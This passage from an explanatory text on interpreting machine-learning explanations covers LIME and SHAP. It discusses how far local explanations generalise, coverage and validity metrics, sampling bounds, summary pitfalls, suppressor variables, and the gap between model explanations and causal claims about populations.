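If a bank claims that its model never uses gender, a single applicant whose prediction changes when only the recorded gender changes refutes the claim. If the prediction stays the same, the model may still use gender for other applicants. *ExSum*, the 2022 paper on drawing general conclusions from local explanations, treats a large weight for one applicant's gender as a reason to suspect discrimination, but requires a population of cases to support a claim that the model generally does or does not discriminate. Sokol and Flach take a stricter view in their fact sheet for LIME, stating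 that its explanations do not generalise beyond the data point. This is slightly too strict, because even one prediction shows something the model can do.

Even an existence claim fails if the explanation is not faithful. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) describes a model that switches between two formulas. A lending version might use income and debt for applicants under 40, and savings and rent for everyone else. Changing only a 30-year-old's savings would never change her prediction. But LIME also changes age in the copies it makes of her record, and savings affect the predictions for copies over 40, so savings can appear in her explanation. "Her savings raised the prediction" would then be false, although the model does use savings for older applicants. Changing only the savings in her record would reveal the mistake. Amoukou and Brunel prove that SHAP values have this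 fault even when the features are independent and the computation is exact, and they report the same fault in LIME.

### The count behind "Posting"

The 2016 newsgroup classifier is a good example of how to move from one explanation to a general claim. The explanation of a single message supported only the claim that the classifier sometimes used the word "Posting". Ribeiro and colleagues found the word in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those texts were in the atheism class, which showed that the problem went well beyond one message.

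The count also limits how much of the classifier's accuracy the word can explain. If the two classes were equally large, more than half of the atheist messages would not contain "Posting", and a rule that labelled every message with the word as atheist and every other message as Christian would be right about 72% of the time. The classifier was right on 94% of held-back messages, so it must have used other cues too. Ribeiro and colleagues found others of the same kind. Even without the message headers, the classifier used the names of frequent posters, which would not help with messages from anyone else.

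A count of training texts shows what the classifier could have learned, but not how often it used what it learned. A researcher could measure how often it used "Posting" by deleting the word from every test message that contains it and counting how many classifications change. This takes one extra prediction per message and would replace the claim that the classifier sometimes relies on the word with a claim about how often it does.

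### Coverage, validity and sharpness

Nobody would conclude from one correctly classified review that a model is good at recognising positive reviews, since a coin toss would be right half the time. They would want a rate, such as 97.6% of positive reviews. *ExSum* applies the same standard to general statements about explanations. It turns each statement into a rule with two parts: the words that the rule applies to, and the range in which their weights should fall. For a rule with one fixed range, three quantities describe its quality:

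coverage = words that the rule applies to / all words

validity = covered words whose weight falls in the range / covered words

sharpness = 1 − (words of any kind whose weight falls in the range / all words)

Sharpness is needed because a rule can always achieve perfect validity by predicting that weights will fall somewhere between the lowest and highest possible values. (In the full definitions, each text counts equally, however long it is.)

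The main example is a film review that a model correctly classified as positive. The word "memorable" had the highest SHAP value in the sentence, 0.48 on a scale where the largest value in the whole test set is 1. It is tempting to conclude that the model gives high weights to strongly positive words. As a rule, this becomes: any word with a more positive sentiment rating than "memorable" has a SHAP value between 0.48 and 1. The rule covered 1.6% of words and held for only 3.1% of those. Widening the range makes it valid but vague:

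| Predicted range | Validity | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 1 | 3.1% | 99.8% |
| −0.01 to 1 | 90.4% | 28.6% |

The wider rule shows little more than that strongly positive words seldom count against a positive classification, because about 71% of all words have weights in its range anyway.

The first impression was partly right, because strongly positive words were about 15 times as likely as other words to have a weight of 0.48 or more. Only 0.2% of all words have a weight that large. The direction of the effect generalised but its size did not, probably because the example came from the top of a list. A word gets there partly through its own meaning and partly through the sentence around it, so a similar word in another sentence will usually have a smaller weight. Readers of LIME lists can easily make the same mistake of expecting equally large weights elsewhere, because the lists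 show only the features with the largest weights.

Small weights can mislead too. In the same sentence, "for" had a weight of −0.02, which suggests that the model ignores grammatical words like this (stop words). But stop words had weights between −0.05 and 0.05 only 64% of the time.

### Inspecting 1, 10 or 30 explanations

The *ExSum* researchers also simulated readers who had inspected 1, 10 or 30 explained sentences and formed rules from them. They tested the rules on 1,910 other sentences. One type of simulated reader had no expectations and predicted that future weights would fall within the middle 90% of the weights seen so far. If the inspected cases represented the model well, these rules would be valid about 90% of the time. The researchers drew the cases either at random, averaging the results of five draws, or with submodular pick, which favours variety:

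| Sentences inspected | Positive words, random | Positive words, submodular | Stop words, random | Stop words, submodular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 63% | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | 75% | 78% | 84% | 72% |
| 30 | 82% | 88% | 86% | 82% |

With one random sentence, the results also depended heavily on which sentence was drawn. The standard deviation between draws was 32 percentage points for positive words and 24 for stop words. With 30 sentences, it fell to 6 and 2 points, respectively.

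Seeing more cases did not help a simulated reader with firm beliefs. This reader expected stop words to have weights between −0.05 and 0.05, and averaged that range with the observed one. Validity with random cases was 58%, 56% and 57% for 1, 10 and 30 sentences. This result follows partly from the design, because the belief counted for half however many sentences the reader saw. No people took part, so the figures measure how much this way of reasoning reduces validity, not how common it is.

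Across all the rules, submodular pick had lower validity than random pick in 10 of 15 comparisons, which the researchers attribute to its including too few common words. It did worse in all six comparisons for stop words but better in four of the six for positive words. For stop words it also produced narrower ranges. With ten sentences, its range covered 13 percentage points fewer of all words than the range from random pick, and 12 points fewer of the stop words. It therefore gave readers a more precise belief that was wrong more often. Random cases are the better choice for learning how large a feature's weights usually are.

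Careful study of many explanations still gave only a rough picture of the model. The researchers spent about three hours using explanations of 300 sentences to build nine rules that covered every word. On new sentences, the rules had a validity of 89.4% and a sharpness of 26.2%. That sharpness means a weight taken from a random word would have satisfied them about 74% of the time.

All these sentiment tests used SHAP. The researchers used LIME on a different model, which judges whether two questions are paraphrases, and did not repeat the comparison of 1, 10 and 30 cases. They built eleven rules from 500 pairs of questions, and the rules held for 90% of words in about 40,000 other pairs. When the model answered "not a paraphrase", words that appeared in only one of the questions nearly always had weights between −0.35 and 0.01, so they usually counted against a match. When it answered "paraphrase",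 the researchers found no useful range for such words. They suggest that every part of two questions must correspond for them to be paraphrases, so the importance of each word depends on all the others. If so, a case narrative would be a better guide to other pairs with the same answer when that answer is "not a paraphrase" than when it is "paraphrase".

### How much a random sample can establish

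Suppose a researcher explains n randomly drawn cases and every one shows the same pattern. If a share π of all cases are exceptions, the chance of drawing none is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on exceptions is the value of π at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − π)ⁿ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Random cases, all showing the pattern | Upper bound on exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
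| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the same formula for small trials in which no patient has a side effect, and warns against concluding that the treatment is harmless. If one randomly chosen case fits a claim about a model, the model could still behave differently in 95% of cases. A sample can't prove that the model always behaves as claimed unless it includes the whole pool. For a pool of 678 people, though, a researcher could explain every prediction and make an exact statement about that pool.

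*VINE* (2019) argues that a data scientist could not realistically debug a model with LIME explanations for ten random records out of 100,000, and that such explanations give no indication of how far they generalise. The first point is right, since ten random records have about a 60% chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of the data. The second is too strong, because if none of the ten records shows a particular fault, we can be 95% confident that it affects no more than about 26% of the data. This bound is practically the same for a dataset of 1,000 records or a million.

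The n in the formula counts only the cases that the claim is about. If 22% of messages contain "Posting", ten random messages will include about two with the word, and two cases that fit the claim give a bound of 78%. For a claim about a rare feature, it is better to draw the sample from the cases that have it. Several words from one review don't count as separate cases, because they share a context.

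Hand-picked cases put no bound on how common a pattern is, because a researcher who reads enough explanations can find several that show even a rare one. Submodular pick gives no bound either, since it doesn't choose cases at random. A random sample also gives no bound if the researcher found the pattern by searching that same sample, because any small set of cases will have something in common by chance. To get a bound, the researcher can write down the claim and then test it on a new random sample.

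Most real patterns have exceptions, so the result is usually a share with a margin of error. If LIME reported that low debt raised the prediction for 34 of 40 randomly drawn low-debt applicants, the estimated share would be 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 93%. This is an estimate of how often LIME reports the effect, and it supports a claim about the model only if the 40 explanations are faithful.

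### Summarising many explanations

The simplest way to summarize a set of explanations is to count how often each feature ranks first. In *Why model why?*, Dieber and Kirrane (2020) trained four models to predict whether it would rain the next day in Australia, ran LIME on 50 observations for each, and copied the results into a spreadsheet by hand. Humidity at 3 p.m. was the top feature in all 50 explanations of the logistic regression and in 42 of the 50 for the decision tree. For the random forest it came first in 21, just behind the day's rainfall with 22, and rainfall ranked highly when the day had been dry. If the observations were a random draw, the logistic regression result would mean that humidity came first in at least 94% of cases. Dieber and Kirrane remark that no benchmark exists for how many explanations are enough, but the formula above provides one for simple claims like this.

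Software more often averages the weights. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers, all of whom used rankings based on the mean absolute value, the average size of a feature's weight with its sign ignored. Okeson and colleagues compared this with three other summaries of SHAP values:

- the range, from a feature's lowest value to its highest;
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th;
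- the share of cases in which the feature is among the top three.

One of their models predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000. Capital gain had a higher mean absolute value than hours worked (0.73 against 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. Capital gain strongly affects the prediction for a minority of people, and the average makes it look important for everyone. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because of a few extreme cases.

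When seven of the developers saw all four rankings, they became less certain that they understood the model. One traced the high rank of capital gain to outliers. Another, working with health data, found a group of patients with an implausibly low diastolic blood pressure, below 20. The developers also worried that comparing rankings would take too long. Everyone saw the usual ranking first, so some of the new doubts may have come from looking at the model a second time.

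An average can also hide weights of opposite sign. In the earlier example of a bank's model, a second job raised the prediction by 0.10 for applicants with a mortgage and lowered it by 0.40 for those without. Suppose 100 applicants have a second job, and 80 of them have a mortgage. If each explanation reports the correct effect, the summaries are:

| Summary of the 100 weights | Value |
|---|---|
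| Mean | 0 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.16 |
| Range | 0.50 |
| Mean with a mortgage | +0.10 |
| Mean without a mortgage | −0.40 |

A reader who saw only the mean would think that the model ignores second jobs. The mean absolute value shows that second jobs matter, but not whether they help or hurt an applicant. The range shows that the effect varies, but only the last two rows identify the 20 people for whom a second job is a serious disadvantage. A researcher has to know or find out that the applicants should be divided by mortgage status.

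Under LIME's default settings, averaging all the weights for a numerical column can also erase the effect of a feature that works in the same direction everywhere. In the f(x) = x example, where a higher input always raises the prediction, the weights for the four quartiles were −0.50, −0.17, +0.17 and +0.50, which average to zero. Reporting the mean for each quartile would keep the effect, since the weights rise steadily from the lowest quartile to the highest.

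Researchers also have to decide how to average a feature's weight when some explanations omit the feature. Suppose one feature has a weight of 0.5 in two of 100 explanations and does not appear in the others, while another has a weight of 0.1 in all 100. Counting absences as zero gives averages of 0.01 and 0.10. Averaging only the explanations that contain the feature gives 0.5 and 0.1, which reverses the ranking. *NormLIME* (2019) uses the second method and also adjusts for how much each feature matters within its own explanation. Either choice can be reasonable if the researcher states it. A missing feature may still have had an effect, because LIME may have dropped it to keep the list short.

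A small set of explanations can sometimes describe a whole model well. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, start with hundreds of local surrogates and test each one on the other cases as well as its own. They then choose a few to maximise

coverage = share of cases that at least one chosen surrogate predicts within a set error

SP-LIME counts the features that appear in the chosen explanations, whereas this measure counts the cases that the explanations account for. For many problems, about five surrogates approximated the black-box model faithfully. A handful of explanations can therefore sometimes be enough, but the evidence for this comes from checking the surrogates against the whole dataset. A reader would also need to know which of the five applies to a given case.

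### Querying the model directly

Many general questions about a model don't require local explanations. To find out how the bank's model treats second jobs, a researcher could remove the second job from each of the 100 applicants' records and compare the predictions before and after. This would take 200 queries and show directly that the prediction falls for 80 people and rises for 20. Running LIME on the same applicants with default settings would take about 500,000 queries, and the answers would depend on the surrogate and the kernel width.

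Established global methods work similarly. A partial dependence plot sets a feature to one value in every record, averages the predictions, and repeats this for other values. Permutation feature importance shuffles a feature's values across records and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. Leave-one-out importance, which Amoukou and Brunel build on, retrains the model without the feature and compares the two versions. This measures how useful the feature is for prediction, which may differ from how much the original model used it. If two features contain nearly the same information, removing either one lowers accuracy only slightly, even if the original model depended heavily on it.

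Global methods can hide subgroups as well. For the 100 applicants, the average prediction is 0.44 with the second job and 0.44 without it, so a partial dependence plot would be flat. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives a measure of what such an average leaves out:

typical deviation = √(average of (effect for each case − average effect)²)

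For the second job, the typical deviation is √(0.8 × 0.10² + 0.2 × 0.40²), or 0.20. With an average effect of 0, this is a clear sign that the feature's effect varies from person to person. *VINE* goes further by finding clusters of cases that depart from the average line and briefly describing each one. *GRANITE* (2026) looks for regions of the data where two kinds of explanation agree. Mortgage status would be the natural way to divide the bank's applicants in either approach.

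These results need margins of error too. *φ-Table* (2025) points out that summaries of attributions are estimates, which can change with the perturbation draws, the fitted model or the sample of cases. Researchers often repeat the calculation of permutation importance on overlapping subsets of the data, so the repeats are not independent. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes software for such methods, warns that the ordinary confidence intervals are then too narrow and offers a correction that widens them.

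Local explanations remain useful when researchers don't yet know what to test. A text classifier may use thousands of words, and a researcher is unlikely to think of testing "Posting" without first seeing it listed in an explanation. Once a researcher suspects a particular word, querying the model directly usually takes less work and gives results that are easier to interpret.

Some methods explain both single predictions and the model as a whole. *GLEAMS* (2024) divides the space of possible inputs into boxes and fits a linear formula to the model's predictions in each. A box's formula explains every case inside it, and combining the formulas gives a global ranking of the features. The boxes have explicit boundaries, so a reader can see which other cases an explanation covers, which a LIME list does not show. But GLEAMS queries the model at points spread across the whole space, so, like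 LIME, it can give weight to combinations of values that no real person has.

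## From the model to claims about a population

A bank could query its loan model on every possible applicant and learn exactly how the model calculates each prediction. The bank would still not know what makes borrowers repay, because many different models can fit the same records. Yet researchers often present an explanation of a model as a finding about people.

### Equally accurate models that use different features

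In an invented company, 30% of staff work overtime, and the same 30% work weekends. Within a year, 20% of them leave, compared with 6% of other staff. One model predicts leaving from overtime alone and another from weekend work alone. The two models give every employee the same prediction, so no test on the company's records could tell them apart. But LIME varies the two columns separately. For someone who works overtime and weekends, it gives overtime a weight of 0.14 in the first model and zero in the second. Both explanations are faithful and stable, but neither shows whether overtime or weekend work leads staff to leave.

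Real features seldom coincide this exactly, but partial overlap is enough to cause problems. Statisticians call disagreement between similarly accurate models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Ragodos and colleagues measured it in the 2026 revision of *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. They generated 81 artificial datasets, kept the ten best models for each, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy, and ranked the features by the average size of their SHAP values. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. Most features' ranks varied much less. Across all the datasets, a feature's highest and lowest ranks differed on average by about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20.

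Ragodos and colleagues suggest training several equally accurate models and checking whether their explanations agree. For LIME, agreement between the models' feature rankings correlated at 0.695 with how well a ranking matched the truth, but only at 0.217 with how often the direction of an effect was right. Agreement is therefore fairly good evidence about which features matter most, but poor evidence about whether they raise or lower the outcome. Models can also agree because they all lack the same information. If the company had recorded overtime but not weekend work, every accurate model would rely on overtime.

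### Features that help the model but have no link to the outcome

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure by 10 points and is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people:

| Age | Blood pressure if healthy | Blood pressure if ill |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 120 | 130 |
| 60 | 130 | 140 |

A reading of 130 means illness at 40 and health at 60, so a good model has to take age into account. This one is right every time, giving 1 for the ill and 0 for the healthy:

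score = (blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100) / 10

In this population, older people have the disease exactly as often as anyone else. If LIME did not divide its columns into bins, it would correctly report that each year of age lowers the score by 0.05. Someone writing up a case might then state that a patient's age lowered her predicted risk, and many readers would wrongly conclude that older people have the disease less often.

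Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) also use age and blood pressure as an example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Age is a suppressor variable in their example, meaning that it has no association with the outcome but improves predictions by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) notes that explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders, which influence both a feature and the outcome. According to Haufe and colleagues, LIME, SHAP and several other popular methods give weight to suppressors.

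This makes it harder for an expert to judge a model from a LIME list. A doctor who knows that the disease is equally common at all ages might reject a perfect model because age is on the list. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) makes this objection to the flu example in the original LIME paper. A similar problem arises in audits for discrimination, because a model may give weight to gender only to remove gender-related variation from another feature.

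The weight for age still has a meaning, because age is informative once blood pressure is known. Among people with a reading of 130, the 40-year-olds are ill and the 60-year-olds are not. The mistake is to conclude that age is informative on its own. LIME's copies also change age while keeping blood pressure fixed, which doesn't happen to real people. If a healthy patient aged from 40 to 60, her blood pressure would rise from 120 to 130 and her score would stay at zero. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how often suppressors distort explanations in practice.

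### An association that is real but not causal

Overtime workers at the invented company really do leave more often, so a model that gives overtime a positive weight has learned something true about the staff. But suppose the company has 1,000 employees in two departments:

| Department | Staff with overtime | Staff without | Leaving rate with overtime | Leaving rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
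| Warehouse | 240 | 70 | 24% | 24% |
| Office | 60 | 630 | 4% | 4% |

Within each department, overtime makes no difference to the leaving rate. The overall rates are still 20% with overtime and 6% without, because most overtime workers are in the warehouse, where the leaving rate is higher, and most other staff are in the office. If the model has no column for department, LIME gives overtime a weight of 0.14. A manager who concluded from this weight that overtime makes people leave might ban it. The model's prediction for each overtime worker would then fall by 14 percentage points, but if the department accounts for the whole difference, just as many people would leave.

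### How often business researchers make this leap

In the first version of their paper, from 2024, Ragodos and colleagues reviewed 150 business papers that had used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42% clearly drew conclusions about the data from explanations of the model, and that another 15% were ambiguous. The result mainly concerns SHAP, which appeared in 91% of the papers, while LIME appeared in 14% (about 21 papers).

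The 2026 revision covers 181 papers and reports problematic claims in 42.5% of them. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest. Whether a claim is acceptable can depend on its wording. For example, "Feature X increases the predicted probability" describes the model, but "Feature X increases customer churn" makes a claim about customers.

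These percentages count unsupported claims, whether or not the claims are true. The reviewers faulted a paper even for writing that a feature "is associated with" a real outcome if the evidence was a SHAP or LIME explanation and the paper did not restrict its interpretation to the model. Many such associations may well exist. The main sample was not random, because the researchers worked through more than a thousand search results and stopped at 150 suitable papers. In the revised review, a language model helped classify the papers, and people settled the disagreements.

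### Tests where the true effects are known

Ragodos and colleagues tested whether such conclusions tend to be right by generating data from rules they wrote. They could then compare the explanations with each feature's marginal effect, which is how much the real outcome differs, on average, when the feature differs by one unit.

One dataset in the 2024 version described loan applicants. For an applicant called John, the SHAP value for marriage had the opposite sign to marriage's true effect. Readers of a narrative based on this SHAP explanation would therefore have learned the reverse of the truth about married borrowers, even if the narrative described the model perfectly. LIME did better than SHAP on the loan data.

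The researchers then scored both methods on 100 simulated datasets, using three measures of agreement with the true effects. In datasets with more than 20 features, LIME's signs were right about half the time, no better than chance. The researchers had switched off the default quartile ranges, which can reverse a sign by themselves, so the ranges did not cause these errors.

The revised version uses two measures. Direction alignment is the share of small changes to a feature for which the explanation and the true rule agree on whether the outcome rises or falls. Strength alignment compares two rankings of the features by importance:

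strength alignment = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. With five features, swapping the first two gives 0.9, and swapping the first and last gives −0.6.

The results were better than in 2024. Both methods scored well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. But LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5 on the worst datasets, and a researcher with real data doesn't know the true rule, so they can't check whether their dataset is one of these. Scores tended to be lower on datasets with correlated features, curved relationships or interactions. The number of features hardly mattered, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding about datasets with more than 20 features. The coin-toss result may therefore depend on details of the 2024 experiment.

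The revised scores may also make LIME look somewhat better than it is. They cover only the five features with the largest average explanation values, whose signs are presumably the easiest to get right. The researchers also applied LIME to the true rule to rank the features by their true importance. If LIME distorts the true rule and the trained model in the same way, the two rankings can agree and both be wrong.

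In a demonstration with 5,000 simulated phone users, average SHAP values incorrectly ranked the influences on whether users downloaded an app. The rule that decided who downloaded it used a coefficient of −2.0 for privacy concern and 0.8 for peer influence, on comparable scales, but peer influence had the largest average SHAP value in the trained model. One likely reason is that users who were more concerned about privacy also tended to be more tech-savvy, which made them more likely to download the app.

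A five-point increase in accuracy was associated with an increase of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction alignment, but some highly accurate models still had misleading explanations. It is less clear whether averaging several LIME runs helps. The main text reports that it improved both strength and direction alignment, while the appendix reports that strength alignment rose but direction alignment fell.

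### What can be said in defence of explanations

LIME was not designed to estimate marginal effects, as Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge. They criticize researchers who use it that way. Their theorem, described earlier, gives conditions under which LIME recovers a linear model's coefficients, but those coefficients match the marginal effects in the population only if the model has learned the true relationship. A researcher with good reason to believe that all these conditions hold could fit an ordinary linear regression to the data and also get margins of error.

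A better defence is that explanations can suggest hypotheses. Ragodos and colleagues recommend this use and give examples. Zhang and Luo used SHAP to find features that might affect whether restaurants survive, then estimated the effects with causal forests, which are designed for that purpose. Senoner and colleagues used SHAP values to relate production settings to quality in manufacturing, then tested the results in practice. A wrong hypothesis does little harm if someone tests it before acting on it. Suppressors will still produce some wrong hypotheses, so Haufe and colleagues doubt that current methods are reliable even for discovery.

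*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares explanations to scientific models, which simplify the world and still help people understand it. On this view, an imperfect explanation can give insight if its users know where it is inaccurate. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects LIME merely because it is approximate. It does not answer Oh and Jin's objection in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), which applies even to explanations that involve no approximation.

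Oh and Jin consider a model that predicts perfectly and an explanation that describes the model perfectly. A researcher checks the predictions against real outcomes and the explanation against the model. Neither check, however strict, can establish that the model reaches its answers in the way the world produces the outcomes. For example, the two models of overtime and weekend work predict equally well, but at least one of them misrepresents why people leave. Oh and Jin conclude that such explanations can't establish how something actually works. They can suggest how it might work, but only with support from outside the model, such as existing theory or an experiment.

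Their argument concerns causes and mechanisms, so it does not rule out more modest claims. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers can use a model to learn about associations in a population if they start with a question about the population and choose a method that answers it. They distinguish this from auditing a model, where even impossible combinations of values can be informative. LIME's usual copies can include such combinations, so they are suitable for an audit but not for learning about people.

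### A rising leaving rate that overtime does not explain

Case narratives are especially weak evidence about change over time. Suppose 30% of the invented company's staff still work overtime in its second year, but the leaving rate rises from 20% to 25% among them and from 6% to 11% among everyone else. The overall leaving rate then rises from 10.2% (0.30 × 20 + 0.70 × 6) to 15.2% (0.30 × 25 + 0.70 × 11).

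The company trains a model on each year's records, using overtime as the only feature, and writes case stories about several employees who left. Overtime appears in every story. For employees who worked overtime, LIME gives it a weight of 0.14 in both years. For the others, LIME gives "no overtime" a weight of −0.14. A manager who read ten such stories, all accurate, could easily conclude that overtime caused the rise.

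The rise can be split into three parts:

change in total = change in overtime share × average gap between the groups + average overtime share × change in rate with overtime + average share without overtime × change in rate without it

With these figures, the rise is 0 × 14 + 0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 5 = 5 points. The first term is zero because overtime did not become more common. Its link to leaving did not strengthen either, since the gap between the groups is 14 points in both years. Overtime therefore explains none of the rise. Leaving became five points more common in both groups, perhaps because other employers raised their pay.

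The total could have reached 15.2% in other ways, and the LIME weights would not reliably show which had happened:

| | Share with overtime | Leaving rate with | Leaving rate without | Total | LIME weight for overtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30% | 20% | 6% | 10.2% | 0.14 |
| Second year, as above | 30% | 25% | 11% | 15.2% | 0.14 |
| Second year, if overtime had spread | 66% | 20% | 6% | 15.2% | 0.14 |
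| Second year, if only overtime workers had left more often | 30% | 36.7% | 6% | 15.2% | 0.31 |

In the third row, the spread of overtime accounts for the whole rise, at least arithmetically. In the second row it accounts for none of the rise, yet the weight is the same. The two rows differ in how many people worked overtime and how often each group left, and LIME's weights include neither.

Overtime could still be worth reducing. If it caused the 14-point gap, ending it in the second year would lower the leaving rate from 15.2% to 11%. But ending it in the first year too would have lowered that year's rate to 6%, so the rise between the two years would still have been five points.

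Overtime was recorded only as yes or no, so the records could hide a change in how many hours of overtime people worked. But longer hours for overtime workers would not directly explain why the leaving rate also rose by five points among people who worked no overtime.

### Analyses that answer questions about people

Each question about the company's staff calls for its own analysis:

| Question | Analysis | Answer for the invented company |
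|---|---|---|
| Do overtime workers leave more often? | Leaving rates for all staff or a representative sample | Yes, 20% against 6% in the first year |
| Is there a gap between people in the same department? | A regression or table that includes department | No, in the first year |
| Does overtime explain the rise? | The same measurements in both years | No, its share and the gap stayed the same |
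| Would less overtime make people stay? | A randomised trial or another causal design | Unknown without further evidence or assumptions |

Descriptive statistics are often enough for claims about a population, and they can appear alongside LIME cases without depending on them. In *Population-level and individual-level explainers for propensity score matching in observational studies*, Ghosh, Amini and colleagues (2022) examined which of 4,042 patients over 70 with head and neck cancer are excluded when researchers compare only treated and untreated people who were about equally likely to receive the treatment. Tables for the whole group showed that the included patients were 77 years old on average and the excluded ones 82 to 84, depending on the method. LIME lists explained individual cases, such as an excluded 90-year-old for whom age had the largest weight. LIME's surrogates fitted poorly,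 with an average R² of 0.16 for excluded patients and 0.55 for included ones, but this did not affect the finding about age, which came from the tables.

A regression estimates how the outcome differs with one feature when the other features in the formula stay the same. The researcher has to state those features and the shape of the relationship. In the first year, a regression on overtime alone would give a gap of 14 points, and adding department would reduce it to zero. Both results are correct, because the first regression compares everyone who works overtime with everyone who doesn't, while the second compares people within the same department.

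Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate the choice of method with a question about Portuguese students: how do mathematics grades vary with grades in Portuguese? A simple regression gave 0.77 extra points in mathematics for each extra point in Portuguese, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. That assumes a straight line. A neural network that used all the available features was more accurate, reducing the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its internal numbers do not correspond to anything about students. To answer the question with the network, the researchers averaged its predictions over the students with each Portuguese grade:

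expected mathematics grade at Portuguese grade p = average prediction for students whose Portuguese grade is p

The other features then vary roughly as they do among real students with that grade, unlike in LIME's copies. The researchers also added copies with Portuguese grades shifted by up to three points, to allow for inconsistent marking. The estimate was precise for grades between 8 and 17 and uncertain outside that range, where there were few students. Freiesleben and colleagues advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to get the answer. The company, for instance, can count who left.

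To study change, a researcher needs measurements defined the same way at each point in time. The company could not have learned from a single year's records whether overtime had spread, however many employees' predictions it explained. If it had started recording short overtime shifts only in the second year, the recorded share of staff with overtime could have risen with no change in anyone's work.

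The most direct evidence of a cause comes from an experiment, such as reducing overtime in randomly chosen teams and comparing how many people leave. Without an experiment, researchers need assumptions about what else affects both the feature and the outcome. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a partial dependence plot, which averages a model's predictions while varying one feature, can show a causal effect if the model predicts as well as possible and the other features meet the back-door criterion. Roughly, those features must account for every common cause and include no consequence of the feature being studied. Researchers can't confirm this from the data alone. For overtime, they would need to be confident that the records included department, pay, workload and anything else that affects both overtime and leaving.

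Even a sound causal estimate applies only to the people included in the analysis. In the cancer data, matching left out between 431 and 650 patients (11% to 16%), depending on the method, and these were disproportionately the oldest. With one common method, 18.5% of the excluded patients were Black, compared with 11.3% of those included. Ghosh and colleagues argue that researchers can't draw causal conclusions about the excluded patients from such data.
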